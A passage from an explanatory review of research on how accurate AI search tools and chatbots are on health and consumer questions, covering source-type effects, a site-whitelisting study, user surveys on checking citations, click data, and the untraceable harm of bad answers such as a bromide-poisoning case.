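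### From wrong pages to unsuitable types

Amirshahi and colleagues sorted pages by content, not publisher, so a blog with correct advice could count as helpful and an official page that contradicted medical consensus could count as harmful. Their results can't support a claim about source types without data on how often each type is wrong.

The results can at least show how much that would matter. If a share *p* of the pages of some type are wrong, and GPT-5 gets one of them at random, then its expected accuracy on the general health questions is:

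accuracy = 98.7% × (1 − *p*) + 43.4% × *p*

If 5% of official pages and 20% of blogs were wrong, accuracy would be 95.9% with an official page and 87.6% with a blog. These error rates are invented for illustration. The blog would still be better than no document, since GPT-5 achieved 81.6% without one. Accuracy falls below that level only when more than about 31% of pages are wrong, but this threshold is rough because the 81.6% comes from only 27 questions.

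For comparison, Fernández-Pichel and colleagues estimated that 10% to 15% of search results, across all source types, gave a wrong answer to the health question. The matrix gives medical blogs a score of 1 but doesn't estimate their error rate, so it can't show whether they are above or below the threshold.

A more direct experiment would give models the same paragraph twice, labelled once as coming from a health agency and once as coming from an anonymous blog. None of the three research teams discussed here that tested documents or filters did this. If the label didn't affect the answers, a suitable publisher would help only because its pages were more often right. But an error on an official page could be especially harmful if models relied more on text with an official label.

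### Restricting search to trusted sites

Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, tested whether limiting which sites a model could search would improve its answers. In March 2025 they put 130 neurology questions to three Perplexity models, first with the whole web available and then with only two sites, those of the American Academy of Neurology and its journals. They asked each question four times per setting. Two neurologists marked each answer as correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which setting had produced it.

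| System | Correct on the open web | Correct with two sites only |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60.4% | 78.1% |
| Sonar-Pro | 79.8% | 87.7% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81.2% | 89.0% |

The improvement is substantial, but it came mainly from inaccurate or incomplete answers becoming correct. On the open web, 11.7% of Sonar's answers were classed as wrong, meaning they gave incorrect or potentially harmful advice. The filter cut this share by about a third, or roughly four percentage points. For the two stronger models, the share of wrong answers hardly changed.

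Masanneck and colleagues also compared each answer's sources with its mark, which the Copilot researchers had not done. For Sonar, the odds of a higher mark were half as high when an answer cited at least one news site, blog or general health portal (odds ratio 0.50). If an answer otherwise had a 60% chance of being correct, halving the odds would reduce that to about 43%. The odds were twice as high when an answer cited one of the two neurology sites. For Sonar-Pro, only the neurology citations made a significant difference, and for Sonar-Reasoning-Pro, neither type of citation did.

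Source type is linked to error in the weakest model, but the link fades in the strongest. Hard questions may explain part of this link, since a model may turn to a health portal when it can't find a guideline. The filter test provides stronger evidence because it used the same questions with and without the filter. Even the best model gained about eight points with the filter.

The test's main weakness is that its questions came from the Academy's own guidelines, so the filter pointed the models to the documents that contained the answers. A filter that allowed only European guidelines might have worked less well. Masanneck and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that source quality was still the main reason for the gain. They point to OpenEvidence, a search tool for health professionals, which got 82.5% of the questions right using biomedical literature that probably includes the Academy's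 publications among many others.

That comparison could equally support the opposite conclusion. OpenEvidence never cited a non-professional source, yet it scored only about one point higher than Sonar-Reasoning-Pro searching the open web. This suggests that much of the eight-point gain came from leading the model to the right documents, not just from excluding blogs. It doesn't prove that filtering by source type is useless, because the two systems differ in other ways.

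Neurology also suits this method because it has detailed guidelines in a few known places. A list of approved sites for tenancy law would need a separate entry for each jurisdiction and updates whenever the law changed. Masanneck and colleagues propose using a separate model to choose the approved sites for each question. That would help only if the model identified the user's problem and location correctly.

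### What companies have changed

Some companies offer control over sources, but the clearest examples, such as OpenEvidence, are for professionals and developers. Masanneck and colleagues also describe Prof. Valmed, a medical system that obtained the European CE mark for regulated products partly because users can trace its evidence. Perplexity's filter was an option in the interface for software developers. A parent who types a question into an ordinary search box is unlikely to set up a list of approved sites.

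When addressing the public, the companies mostly emphasise links and warnings. In their replies to Which?, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI said users could check sources, and Google added that Gemini recommends professional advice on sensitive topics. OpenAI called GPT-5 its most accurate model. None of these replies included error rates from before and after a change.

Which?'s two tests don't show an improvement either:

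| Tool | Overall score, 40 mixed questions | Overall score, 15 money questions (later) |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71% | 60% |
| AI Overviews | 70% | 63% |
| Gemini | 69% | 68% |
| Copilot | 68% | 66% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 60% |
| Meta AI | 55% | Not tested |

Every tool that was in both tests scored lower in the later one. This doesn't mean they got worse, because the questions and marking criteria changed, and the money questions may have been harder. To measure progress, Which? would have to repeat the questions with the same marking scheme, and record the sources of the right answers as well as the wrong ones.

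## Surveys of how people use and check the sources

Few people check the sources behind an AI search answer, which matters because a wrong answer mainly causes harm when someone acts on it without checking. After Which? published its tests, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI replied that users could check these sources.

### Who asks, and why

KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, surveyed 2,480 adults in May 2026 and found that 31% used social media at least monthly for health information and advice, and 29% used AI tools or chatbots, up from 17% two years earlier. The question listed ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as examples, so people who read AI Overviews may not have counted them. It also listed YouTube as social media, so the 31% may include people who watch a hospital's videos.

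The figures for less regular users are less reliable. According to KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (March 2026), 32% of adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. In May, about 60% said they used AI for this at least occasionally. Use is unlikely to have almost doubled in two months, so the wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference.

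KFF also asked people why they turned to social media. For AI, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, quote some of the reasons from KFF's March poll. These are the shares of users who gave each one as a major reason:

| Major reason | Social media | AI |
|---|---|---|
| To learn from people with the same condition or similar experiences | 36% | No figure |
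| To get quick or immediate information | 35% | 65% |
| To look things up in private | No figure | 36% |
| No regular doctor, or couldn't afford one | 17% | 18% and 19%, as separate reasons |

KFF's full results show that another 41% of social media users called similar experiences a minor reason. Similar experiences were a major reason for 44% of users under 30 but only 21% of those aged 65 or over.

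AI users mostly wanted speed, so an AI tool that bases its answer on a forum thread may be giving anecdotes to someone who wanted a quick fact.

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026), published by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, reports that people use chatbots for purposes such as diagnosing themselves and understanding lab results. Nearly all who use chatbots for health find the information helpful, though that doesn't make it accurate.

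### How many people check

KFF asked about checking only for social media. Among people who used it for health information, 36% said they followed up with a doctor every time or most of the time, 35% with another online source such as WebMD, and 21% with a government health agency's website.

KFF suggests people may skip these checks because they trust their own judgement. In the same poll, 56% of adults were confident they could tell whether health information from AI was true or false. The share was 69% among those who used AI for health at least monthly and 51% among everyone else. Regular users may have become better at spotting errors, or confident people may use AI more.

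Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, did ask about chatbots. They surveyed 297 people in several countries about the health information they had found online in the past year:

| Source | Users | Cross-checked the information | Followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | 291 | 49.5% | 63.2% |
| Health websites | 203 | 31.0% | 65.0% |
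| Social media | 119 | 36.4% | 50.0% |
| Health forums | 84 | 22.6% | 58.3% |
| AI chatbots | 63 | 19.4% | 48.4% |

Chatbots had the lowest rates in both columns, although people checked health apps and voice assistants even less. Yun and Bickmore describe chatbot users as more cautious. That fits with people following chatbot advice less often. It doesn't fit with their checking it less often, unless they saw no point in checking advice they had already decided to ignore. People with a more favourable attitude to AI also tended to check less, though the correlation was weak (−0.13).

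The chatbot figures come from only 12 people who checked and 30 who followed the advice. With a sample that small, the true rates for similar users could be about 11% to 31% for checking and 36% to 61% for following, so chatbot users may not differ from forum users. The participants were also paid survey-takers from the recruitment site Prolific, who tend to be comfortable with technology.

Yun and Bickmore ran their survey in May 2024, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT's search mode, so many of the chatbot answers probably had no links to check. The chatbot users who explained how they checked answers mostly mentioned Google searches and reputable health websites. None mentioned asking a doctor, which was the most common way respondents checked information from search engines.

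### How often people open the links

Browsing records are a better guide to checking than people's memories. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used data from a panel of Google users:

| | Pages with an AI Overview | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with a click on a source cited in the AI Overview | 1% | Not applicable |
| Visits with a click on a search result | 8% | 15% |
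| Visits that ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The differences in how often people clicked on results and ended their sessions remained after the researchers controlled for features of the query. Pew published identical percentages in July 2025, so the browsing probably took place in early 2025 or before.

In 99% of visits, then, readers saw at most a cited source's name or an extract beside the answer. People may open more links when their health or savings are at stake, but these figures combine searches on all subjects. The surveys above asked only about health, so these figures are the closest evidence here of how savers and tenants behave.

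Agnoli and colleagues found that 327 of the 3,481 AI Overviews they collected for medical questions (9.4%) cited no source, leaving readers with no links to check. The questions behind these answers were about 80% longer on average than the rest, and AI Overviews were less likely to cite sources for more complex and riskier questions.

### Whether links raise trust regardless of what they show

A link can affect readers who never open it. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this in which 303 people each put ten questions of their own to a chatbot in March 2024 and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw no links, one link or five. Of those who saw links, some saw the top Google results for the text of the answer and others saw random links from other people's questions.

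Participants trusted answers with links more, and five links raised trust no more than one did. According to the paper's abstract, even random links raised trust, but the detailed results are less clear. Participants trusted answers with random links less than those with relevant ones. The main text directly compares random links with no links only for answers whose links participants had checked. Average trust there was 7.55 with random links and 7.73 with none, not a significant difference. The analysis also seems to treat about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave around ten, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

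Participants checked links on 9.8% of the answers that had them, but 42% of the participants who saw links checked at least once. Checking only meant hovering the mouse over a link to see its address. Participants who checked trusted the answer less, perhaps because they already had doubts.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) provides stronger evidence that a bad link can raise trust. In a randomised experiment with a pre-published analysis plan, the researchers showed search answers to a large, representative sample of the US population. Links and citations significantly increased trust in AI answers, even when they were incorrect or invented. However, participants trusted AI search less than ordinary search on average.

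Ding and colleagues did not vary the kind of publisher, so their results can't show whether people trust an answer more when it links to a health agency than when it links to a wellness blog. The results do suggest that readers may put less trust in the AI Overviews without sources.

### What forums are good for

"Can I take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets?" is a safety question. A pharmacist can look up the answer, which a forum can at best repeat. But someone who has just started the tablets may also want to know what the first month was like for other people. A leaflet may list dizziness as a common side effect, but it won't describe how people managed at work or what helped them.

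The same is true outside medicine. An insurer's policy document sets out what is covered, but other customers may know which letter led the company to reopen a rejected claim. A tax office may publish a target for paying refunds, while people on a forum can report how long they have been waiting this year. Official pages on these subjects would get a 5 in the suitability matrix without answering either question. Google's guidelines accept first-hand accounts for needs like these.

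Many questions mix the two kinds. Someone who asks "is it normal to feel dizzy on these tablets?" may want to hear from others who take them, but also needs to know whether to call a doctor. Twenty posts saying that the dizziness passed could falsely reassure someone whose dizziness is a sign of something serious. The posts also can't show how common the problem is, because people with side effects have more reason to write about them. An AI tool could take the safety advice from a health agency and the experiences from the forum, if it makes clear which is which.

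One objection is that AI summaries remove the cues that help readers recognise an anecdote, such as a username, a date or a reply from someone who had the opposite experience. This objection also applies to the thread on cancer survival. In *Invisible prescribers*, van Kolfschooten and Gross (2025) make the related point that Google has replaced its familiar list of links with a box containing a confident, seemingly authoritative answer.

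The browsing data support this objection. If people open a cited source on only 1% of visits, hardly anyone sees the thread's own cues. The forum's name may still appear beside the answer. Some readers also notice where links lead, since Ding's participants trusted answers with irrelevant links less. But a site's name doesn't show whether a sentence in the answer is based on one post or many.

However, the cues may protect readers less than the objection assumes. In Yun and Bickmore's survey, 58.3% of forum users followed the advice they found and only 22.6% cross-checked it, although they could presumably see who had written it and when. Some of that advice was no doubt about coping, which needs less checking, but nothing in the survey suggests that forum readers are more careful than chatbot users.

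Researchers could test this directly by showing people the same posts about a side effect as a thread, as a summary that says who is speaking, and as a summary that doesn't, then asking how common and how serious they thought the side effect was. Google has tried something like the second format in What People Suggest, a feature announced in 2025 that grouped online comments about a health condition by theme.

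### Harm that leaves no record

When someone acts on a bad answer and falls ill, there may be no way to trace the cause. DeVerna and colleagues describe a 60-year-old man who had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and asked ChatGPT how to cut chloride from his diet. Following its advice, he replaced the salt with sodium bromide and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. His doctors learned about ChatGPT only after days of treatment, when he was well enough to explain. They couldn't retrieve the conversation, so they never learned exactly what it had said.

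DeVerna and colleagues contrast this with older forms of health guidance. A doctor's advice goes into the patient's chart, a harmful drug leads to an adverse-event report, and regulators can see a misleading advertisement. A chatbot conversation is normally visible only to the user and the company. If the chatbot wrongly reassures the user about a symptom, even the user may never connect a late diagnosis with that conversation.

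Many chatbots let users reopen old conversations, so the claim that no record exists outside the platform is a little too strong. AI Overviews are harder to reconstruct. The citations for trending searches changed quickly, so a patient who repeats a search a week later may get a different answer with different sources.

This argument is about missing evidence, so it can't show that harm is common, but it is a reason not to be reassured by a lack of reported cases. Without that evidence, researchers also can't tell how many of the people who were harmed had read an answer based on an unsuitable source. To find out, they would need both the conversations and the pages the model retrieved.

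DeVerna and colleagues want users to have a legal right to their own health conversations with AI, and want companies to report harmful ones the way drug makers report side effects. They doubt companies would report fully on themselves, so they also call for independent researchers to have access. That access would need strict limits, because people tell chatbots things they might not tell anyone else.

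They also recommend that AI tools answer health questions only from sources vetted by professional medical societies. This would suit the question about ibuprofen, but applying it to every health question would exclude the forum threads that many people are looking for, unless the societies also vetted patient communities.

DeVerna and colleagues argue that the law should hold AI companies responsible for harmful medical answers, as it does doctors. They cite a preliminary ruling from May 2026, in which a Munich court ordered Google to stop repeating false claims about certain publishers in AI Overviews. The case concerned damage to reputations, not health, but the court treated the AI-written statements as Google's own and rejected the argument that advising users to check the results freed Google from responsibility.
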